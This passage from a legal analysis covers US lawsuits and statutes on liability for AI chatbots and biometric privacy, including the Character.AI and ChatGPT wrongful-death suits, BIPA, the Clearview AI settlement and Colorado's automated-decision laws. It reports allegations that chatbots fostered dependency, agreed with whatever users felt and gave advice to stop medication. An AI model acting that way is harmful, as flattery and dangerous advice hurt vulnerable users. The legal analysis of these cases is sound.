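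Conway, in the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case go forward in May 2025. The order treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. Others concerned the company's choices, such as not checking users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The claim in that case concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

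On the negligence claim, Conway agreed with the defendants that under Florida law a company ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital might. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged such a risk by describing what the company knew before release. On the failure to warn, the defendants said that Garcia should have alleged a habit of reading warnings. Conway found no authority for that requirement, and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger.

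Garcia's claims for deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and violation of a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16 also survived. Conway permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct had to target Garcia herself or happen in her presence. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request.

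Conway kept Google in the case on two theories, that it had supplied a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute one. Garcia alleged that the model behind the characters originated at Google, that Google's staff had written about the dangers, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. This may be the most important part of the order for developers that license models to other companies, because a component maker can be liable for the finished product if it substantially participates in the integration that makes the product defective.

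Conway did not decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words, much as players have a right to video games. Conway held that the company could assert its users' rights, but that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were at that stage. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law overstated the ruling in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that the outputs are not protected speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal, but the court denied the request in July 2025.

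Conway also left open whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. She found that the complaint could conceivably support treating them and the company as one, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence before the founders could object again.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The agreement also covered both founders, according to ABC 17 News. So no jury heard the evidence, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with the order. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, a prediction the settlements leave untested.

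### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the litigation is now against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in California. The main group of cases is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which puts similar suits from different California courts before one judge. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own damages, unlike in a class action. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that a judge granted coordination of twelve cases on 3 February 2026 and paused them until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination. Two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which sues on behalf of a dead woman's estate, opposed it.

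The petition argued that the cases belong together because they involve the same version of ChatGPT. Every plaintiff could also use the same internal documents. Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency by having it remember intimate details, express human-like empathy and tend to agree with whatever the user felt. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the suits, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, whose parents blame an upgrade to a model called GPT-4o.

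Coordinating the suits saves the parties from arguing the same points repeatedly, but different states' laws may still apply to different plaintiffs. Another of the coordinated suits concerns Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia. A California judge would compare California's and Georgia's interests before choosing which state's law to apply, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to ask for Georgia's narrow rule on suicide.

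Lawsuits over the same events can proceed in state and federal court at once. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's claim is in state court and a claim over his suicide is in federal court, and the two rely on largely the same legal theories. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the federal case while the state case proceeds, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything.

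Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints and eight from state attorneys general in one week of October. Three of that month's suits came from Tech Justice Law (2026), including one concerning a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father, who lives in Lebanon, was among the families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December. It was still undecided then whether OpenAI was liable to any of them.

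The shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025 raises the question of whether an AI company owes duties to strangers. The widow of a man who died there sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August 2026 (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

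Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may have a stronger argument on foreseeability. They sued in San Francisco over a February 2026 school shooting in their town, and Michigan Public (2026) reported their allegation that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for violent planning and told nobody. If that is true, the company can hardly claim it had no warning, though a judge could still find it had no duty to act. Causation remains a problem in all the shooting cases because a jury must decide what the attacker would have done without a chatbot. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims will depend on that question.

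### Statutes that change tort rules for AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. A company can still raise other defences, including that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law saves plaintiffs from having to fight over the autonomy defence, but its practical effect may be modest because courts might well have rejected that defence anyway. Manufacturers have not escaped liability by saying that their brakes failed on their own, and courts could have treated software the same way.

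Companies can also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, though it fits poorly with text generated by a company's own model.

Some legislators have proposed limiting developers' liability. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Because the bill covers only disasters, it would not protect a company from a suit over one family's injuries. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, covered ordinary injuries and would have given developers a defence if an approved private body had certified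 their safety practices.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill took the opposite approach, proposing to make developers strictly liable when an AI system injures someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a human would have been a tort. Such a law would largely remove the FSU plaintiffs' need to prove a duty.

### Whether fifty versions of tort law are a problem

One view is that AI needs no special treatment, because manufacturers have always dealt with differences like these when selling across state lines. Ford sells the same Explorer in Texas and Montana and defends it under each state's own law. Insurers account for these differences in their premiums, and a tort judgment normally orders a company to pay money rather than redesign its product. On this view, judges in different states can also learn from one another while the technology is new.

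Companies argue that because an AI product is identical everywhere, the state most generous to plaintiffs in effect sets the standard for the whole country. But the same is true of the Ford Explorer. The argument is stronger where the only fix is retraining the model, and weaker where an age check or a warning would be enough.

A better objection is that a state with generous injury law can shift costs to other states. Its injured residents collect the award, while customers in all fifty states pay higher prices or lose a useful product. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), thinks strict liability in particular would discourage AI systems whose large benefits are hard for a court to see. If he is right, one state's courts could deprive the whole country of those benefits.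 However, states that restrict claims also shift costs, because a family with no claim at home bears the whole loss from a product that made money nationally.

Plaintiffs from outside California are suing there, which also weakens the complaint about fifty regimes. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, saying ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The Lebanese and Canadian families also sued there. For now, OpenAI's bigger difficulty is probably uncertainty about how California courts will answer the product question.

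### The four chatbot customers

Some real lawsuits closely resemble the case of the four customers who stopped taking their bipolar medicine. In one, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medicine before she died.

Negligence is the safest claim for all four plaintiffs. A company whose app talks to people under stress can foresee questions about medicine, so the parties will argue over what the company tested and whether the app's advice caused the relapse. All four plaintiffs need a doctor to testify about the cause.

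Product liability claims are harder to make if judges follow Conway, because "Stop taking it today" is content. The customers would have to present it as a design failure, such as the lack of a filter that sends questions about prescriptions to a pharmacist. The Californian could ask the jury what an ordinary user expects of a companion app. The Texan would have to prove that the filter was feasible, probably through a software expert. If the chatbot was giving therapy, the Illinoisan could also argue that the company broke the state's law reserving therapy for licensed professionals, a violation that counts as evidence of negligence there. Any of them could also sue the developer that licensed the model, on the theory that kept Google in Garcia's case, but they would need evidence that the developer did more than supply a component that wasn't defective.

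Suppose each customer proves their claim, and the jury counts only the $30,000 hospital bill as damages. If the jury finds each customer 40 percent to blame for not calling a doctor, the Californian, the Illinoisan and the Texan each receive $18,000. At 60 percent, the Californian receives $12,000 and the other two receive nothing. If the fourth customer's state follows Virginia's rule, that customer receives nothing in either case.

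The four might never get to court, since companies have answered some families by demanding private arbitration. Even in court, the medical and software experts could cost more than $30,000, and a lawyer paid only out of the winnings might turn down all four.

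## Privacy claims: what residents of different states can recover

A lawyer who turned down the four chatbot customers' injury claims might still consider a privacy claim over the company's recordings of their voices. A privacy claim avoids the dispute over medical evidence, but only a few states have privacy statutes that provide statutory damages. In other states, only a public official can sue, or the customer has to rely on the tort of intrusion, which requires an invasion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A company that kept recordings of what its customers knowingly said to an app would have a good chance of defeating that claim.

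### Illinois: a fixed sum for each person

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 regulates how private companies handle fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It also needs consent to share the data and can't sell the data at all.

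The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (740 ILCS 14/20) lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that his mother could sue on his behalf without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

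Courts then had to decide how to count violations. A White Castle employee had scanned her fingerprint every time she used the company's computer system, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arose with each scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court suggested that legislators look at the problem, and they amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. Collection and disclosure still count as separate violations, so a company that recklessly took a customer's voiceprint and gave it to its model supplier could owe that customer $10,000.

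The amendment did not mention lawsuits that were already under way. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that it applies to them too. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan he could have claimed $7.5 million, but he can now claim $5,000. Clay and the other plaintiffs argued that turning thousands of violations into one changes people's rights, and that Illinois courts don't apply such changes retroactively. Brennan answered that the legislature had changed only the remedy, not the companies' duties. The opinion treated even the single award as discretionary, because the statute provides that a winner "may" recover.

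Federal judges can only predict what Illinois's own courts will do. After the ruling, the law firm Thompson Coburn noted that the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the question, and a commentary on the legal site Mondaq said the Illinois Supreme Court could still settle it.

A generous statute does not help someone who can't show that the company holds their biometric data. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a proposed class action by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The Illinois chatbot customer has a similar problem, because a voice recording is not necessarily a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements that can identify the speaker. In a pending case described in Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA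 Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a federal judge let an Illinois woman proceed because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her.

Tapping "I agree" may matter less in Illinois than elsewhere. Illinois has accepted electronic signatures as written releases since 2024, but the company must still give the required notice first, and general terms that never mention voiceprints don't do that. Under other laws, broader consent can be enough. In September 2026, a judge in California dismissed a separate voiceprint suit against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

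### Texas and Washington: other enforcers

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, with duties much like those in Illinois's BIPA. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, a voiceprint or the geometry of a face for a commercial purpose. The penalty, up to $25,000 per violation, is higher than any amount set in BIPA. But only the attorney general can sue, and the money goes to the state.

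Facebook scanned photographs in both Illinois and Texas to suggest whom users should tag. Illinois users began suing in 2015 and settled for $650 million, which gave about 1.6 million people roughly $400 each. Texas first used its law in 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Google settled with Texas in 2025 for $1.375 billion, although that sum also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. It settled with Illinois users over face recognition in Google Photos for $100 million. Other private BIPA settlements were smaller, including TikTok's at $92 million and Snap's at $35 million.

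Meta paid nearly the same amount per resident in the two states, about $50 in Illinois and $45 in Texas. A determined attorney general can therefore get as much from a company as a class action can. But no Texan received a cheque, and the attorney general's office brought no case under the Texas law in its first thirteen years.

Washington's 2017 biometric law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and its rule is weaker than Illinois's. It doesn't cover data generated from photographs, so it would not have applied to Facebook's tagging feature.

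Washington went further in 2023 with a health data law that covers voice recordings from which software could extract an identifier, as well as information about a person's medical conditions. Individuals can sue under it only through the state's consumer protection act, which requires an injury to their business or property. A Washingtonian who had told the chatbot about a bipolar diagnosis might recover the $20 subscription fee, which a judge could triple to $60, so a lawyer would take the case only as a class action.

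### General privacy acts

About twenty states have general privacy acts that let residents see, correct and delete the data larger businesses hold on them. Most of these acts also require consent before a business uses sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers or a medical diagnosis. As written, they protect more than BIPA does, because they cover the chatbot's transcripts as well as the customer's voice.

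Almost all of these acts rule out private suits. In Virginia and Texas the attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation, but only if the company fails to fix the problem within 30 days of being notified. In California a specialised privacy agency enforces the act alongside the attorney general. Individuals there can sue only over certain data breaches, for roughly $100 to $800 each. The Californian might have this claim if hackers stole the chatbot company's unencrypted records, but would not if the company merely used the same records without permission.

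### California's wiretap law and chatbots

California residents have therefore turned to an older statute, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), passed in 1967 to deal with phone taps and hidden microphones. It lets people sue even if they lost nothing, for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater. One part of the act forbids outsiders to listen in on a communication without everyone's consent, and another forbids recording a confidential conversation without it. *Kearney* applied the recording rule to the Atlanta brokers.

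In a typical chatbot case, a shopper types into the chat window on a retailer's website, and an outside vendor runs the chat software. The retailer can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, so the shopper argues that the vendor did, with the retailer's help. Federal judges in California disagree about whether the vendor counts as an outsider to the conversation. Some treat it as the retailer's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the messages for its own purposes. Others consider it an outsider if it is able to use them that way, even if it never does.

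A judge took the broader view in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). Google's AI had transcribed customer service calls to companies such as Verizon and Hulu and suggested replies to the staff. Google said that its contracts barred it from training models on the calls without its clients' permission, but the judge allowed the case to continue because Google had the technical ability to use the calls. A case that survives that stage can still end without a payment. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit ended a shopper's case over the chat window on Converse's website because she had no evidence that the chat vendor had read her messages in transit.

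The Californian chatbot customer would argue that the developer that licensed the model was listening in, if the developer received the customer's words in real time and could reuse them. The company would answer that the customer agreed to this in the terms of service. A judge would also have to decide whether California's 1967 privacy law protects conversations with a machine. Still, the claim is worth pursuing at $5,000 per customer, and thousands of customers could bring it together.

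| Law | Who is protected | Who may sue | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | People whose biometric data a private company handles, mainly in Illinois | The person | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual loss if greater |
| Texas biometric law | People whose biometric data a company captures for a commercial purpose | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, to the state |
| Washington biometric law | Much the same, but not for data generated from photographs | Attorney general | Civil penalties, to the state |
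| Washington health data law | People whose health or biometric data a company handles | The person or the attorney general | Proven loss to business or property, which a judge can triple within a limit |
| General privacy acts, outside California | Residents | Attorney general | Often up to $7,500 per violation, to the state |
| California CIPA | People whose communications someone intercepts or records | The person | $5,000 per violation, or triple the loss if greater |

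The amounts in the last column explain why some companies withhold face and voice features from Illinois but not from states with similar duties.

### The federal rule on concrete injury

Even where a statute lets people sue without proving a loss, a federal court may refuse to hear the case. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court reads this to require a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report linked his name to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had matched people to the list by first and last name alone. A class of 8,185 people sued, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

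TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to businesses. It had the same false alert on file for the other 6,332 but had not sent it to anyone during the period the case covered. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 could recover damages. An injury must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The Court compared a false report that reaches a business to defamation, and an unsent alert to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't make a federal court award damages to someone the violation did not harm.

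Many biometric claims pass this test, because federal appeals courts have compared scanning a face or fingerprint without consent to a traditional invasion of privacy. A claim that a company failed to publish its data-retention policy usually doesn't pass. If the company in the chatbot case had secretly made a voiceprint of the Illinoisan's voice, a federal court would probably hear the claim, but a claim based only on an unpublished policy would probably belong in an Illinois court.

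This rule doesn't bind state courts. If a company moves such a case to federal court and the judge finds no injury, the judge must send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. Some plaintiffs plan for this, and the tactic is older than *TransUnion*. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* describes a 2021 case in which Illinois residents deliberately claimed only a bare violation of BIPA so that they could stay in state court.

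The 2024 amendment adds another reason for BIPA cases to stay in state court. One person's claim for $5,000 is far below the $75,000 normally needed to move such a case to federal court. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that limiting the plaintiff to one recovery brought one of the cases decided with *Clay* below that threshold. Large class actions can still go to federal court under a separate rule.

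Some claims fail in both federal and state court. Ernesto Limon accused a convenience store chain, Circle K, of using an unlawful form to get his consent to a background check, and a federal court found no concrete injury. Limon sued again in California's courts, and in 2022 a state appeals court held that a claim under the federal credit reporting law needed a concrete injury there too. Suing in state court therefore helps such plaintiffs only if the state allows recovery for violations that caused no measurable harm, as Illinois does under BIPA.

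### Clearview AI and the value of a face

The company in the 2021 case, Clearview AI, copies photographs from social media and other public websites and uses AI to measure the faces in them. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. By October 2025 the company said it had collected more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). It collected them regardless of where people lived, so a Texan and an Illinoisan in the same group photograph were treated the same way.

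People across the country sued after the *New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, and a federal court in Illinois took charge of eleven proposed class actions. Class members' claims depended on their state. Illinois members could sue under BIPA. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians relied on laws about the commercial use of a person's identity and similar wrongs, none written for biometric data. Everyone else had only an unjust enrichment claim, which the appeals judges later called speculative.

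The mediator, a retired federal judge, said that Clearview, a start-up, could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The parties instead agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company if it was sold or went public. A court-appointed official could instead sell the class's interest or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each member from California, New York or Virginia five, and each member from anywhere else one.

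Suppose 100,000 Illinoisans, 500,000 people from the other three states and two million from the rest of the country had filed claims. The fund would have been divided into 5.5 million shares worth about $9.41 each before legal fees, so an Illinoisan would have received $94, a Californian $47 and a Texan $9.41.

Twenty-three attorneys general opposed the deal, noting that class members might get nothing, while comparable privacy settlements had guaranteed a sum, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. They also objected that the deal let Clearview keep using members' faces, and asked that it at least let everyone in the country opt out, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported. The trial judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025. Two members of the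 nationwide class appealed, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen.

The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of the Clearview settlement on 13 July 2026, though it rejected most of the objectors' arguments (Hamilton 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). The court found that an uncertain stake could be fair when the likely alternative was bankruptcy. It also found that the settlement didn't need to restrict Clearview's business, partly because an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA.

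The settlement failed because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get one share. Every class representative who approved it came from one of the four favoured states. All eight original representatives had rejected it, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others. Hamilton accepted that BIPA claims are worth more than the rest, and noted that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinoisans. But the ten-to-one ratio might be too generous to Illinois or not generous enough, and the court could not tell without separate representatives and lawyers for the nationwide group. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties can negotiate again or litigate.

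Hamilton also observed that Clearview had extended its opt-out programme to states such as California and Virginia when new privacy laws there required it. These general privacy acts, which have no private right of action, changed what the company does but didn't produce any money for residents. A separate suit by Californians is due to go before a jury in Alameda County on 1 March 2027.

### Fines that Europe can't collect

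European regulators took a much harder line, finding that Clearview had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which can apply to foreign companies that monitor people in Europe. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and France fined it the same amount that year. France added a further penalty in 2023, either for not paying the original fine, according to Fortune (2024), or for disobeying the regulator's order, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. In 2024 the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million and issued four orders that in effect told it to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The total came to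 nearly €100 million.

Clearview had not paid any of its European fines by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that European law doesn't apply to it. Regulators found no assets there to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected payment and had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

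Even if collected, the fines would have gone to governments, and the people in the photographs would have received nothing, as in Texas. But Texas could make Meta pay because Meta does business there and would have to obey a Texas court.

The Dutch regulator has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could lead to jail for the company's executives, particularly if they travel to Europe.

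Clearview has broken its silence only in Britain, where it has contested a fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues partly that its clients are foreign states and that British privacy law doesn't cover their police and security work. If the regulator wins, it will still have to find a way to collect the money from a company in New York.

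## Consumer protection and automated decisions: who may enforce the rules

Texans whose faces Facebook scanned had to rely on their attorney general to sue. People misled by an AI company or rejected by hiring software often have to do the same. Nearly every state lets customers sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, but many allow it only if the customer lost money or property. An attorney general can usually sue without showing that any customer lost money or property, and can ask for a penalty for each violation.

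### Old consumer laws and new products

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their choice. The Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Many states have borrowed that unfairness test, and states have begun to apply both tests to AI products.

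In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million. The office alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the lender had failed to test for such effects. Massachusetts had no statute on AI in lending, so the state relied on its general consumer law and on fair-lending law.

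Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company misled families about how safe its chatbot app was for children. The state has to prove what the company told the public and what it knew, but not that a character's words caused a particular death, as Megan Garcia would have had to prove in her Florida lawsuit. Attorneys general have since filed complaints against OpenAI too.

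Consumer law works less well when software makes a decision about someone. An applicant screened out by a program hasn't been lied to, and because they haven't bought anything, the consumer statute in many states doesn't cover them. Several states have therefore written separate rules for automated decisions, and Colorado has done so twice.

### The law that Colorado never enforced

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which made or substantially influenced decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including both deliberate bias and unintended effects on a protected group.

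Under that law, an employer that screened applicants with such a system would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact at least once a year. New York City's hiring-audit law still requires something similar. An employer that found its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A company that did all this would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. But only the attorney general could have enforced the act, so even the strong version would have given rejected applicants no right to sue.

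Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to change it before it took effect. He objected that it would regulate discriminatory results regardless of intent. Federal employment law has done that since 1971, so the act mainly added a duty for companies to look for such results themselves and keep records of what they found. The cost of this work was a better objection, particularly for a small company using software it hadn't built. The act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from much of the paperwork, provided they didn't train the system on their own data.

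Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend Colorado's 2024 AI law (Ballard Spahr, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). They had already postponed its start to 30 June 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026) when a suit by xAI, which the Justice Department joined, halted enforcement in April. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May (Digital Policy Alert timeline), and Governor Polis signed it two days later. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad bipartisan support for the bill.

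### What replaced it

Colorado's new AI act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among the old act's most controversial parts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes what remains as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

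Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill excludes spell checkers. It also excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them.

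A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The person can then correct false information, such as a wrong employment date, but the deployer doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores, such as a low mark for reliability. The person can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it, but the deployer has to offer the review only so far as it is "commercially reasonable".

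The old act would have required employers to look for patterns across all their applicants. Under the new act, employers explain each rejection separately, so an applicant can't tell whether the software rejects older people more often than younger ones. This is the biggest loss from the change, because an applicant with a polite and accurate explanation may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

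In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the office thinks a company can still fix a violation, it must send a notice and allow a 60-day cure period before taking action. A company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance, and the cure provision expires at the start of 2030. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, which carry penalties of up to $20,000 each. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many cure periods it offered.

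The act creates no private right of action, but it preserves existing ones and clarifies one of them. Both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination law for decisions that the software materially influenced, and a court must divide the fault between them. Suppose a job applicant wins $100,000 and the jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the software company. She would normally collect $30,000 from that company and $70,000 from the employer. The act voids contract clauses that would shift one company's own share to the other. It makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the software in a way the developer never intended.

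### The October draft rules

The act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* began with a first draft on 11 August. Weiser's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, when the rules were not yet final. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, expected the final version only shortly before the deadline.

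Much of the argument is over employers' claims that a person, not the software, made the decision. In August the attorney general's office offered alternative standards for "materially influence", and the employment lawyers at Fisher Phillips (2026) told clients to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered. The October draft settles on one standard and keeps a presumption that the software's output about a person influenced the decision if the decision-maker looked at it and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently considered substantial information.

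Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for her own reasons. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone proves little. But it makes sense to put the burden on the employer, because the employer has all the evidence about how its reviewer reached the decision and the applicant has none. Without some presumption, a manager could take the company outside the act by approving every recommendation after a glance.

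The sides also disagree about how specifically deployers must identify their data sources. The October draft requires them to name each source, including data brokers, courts and schools. Business groups want to give categories, such as "public records". The statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, which favours the attorney general's reading. A person would also struggle to correct a data broker's mistake without knowing which broker made it. The Chamber's objection to tracing every upstream supplier is stronger, because an employer may have no contract with most of them.

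Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called them a positive step but testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. This could happen during human review. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and the software refuses her. The employee reviewing the decision can stop after confirming that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, without looking at the rest of her finances.

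The same draft is stricter about housing. A landlord's software might decide that a tenant is unlikely to pay, based on a list of lease violations that doesn't show that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable in this case because losing a home means losing a basic need. The reviewer must consider the new evidence without help from any automated tool.

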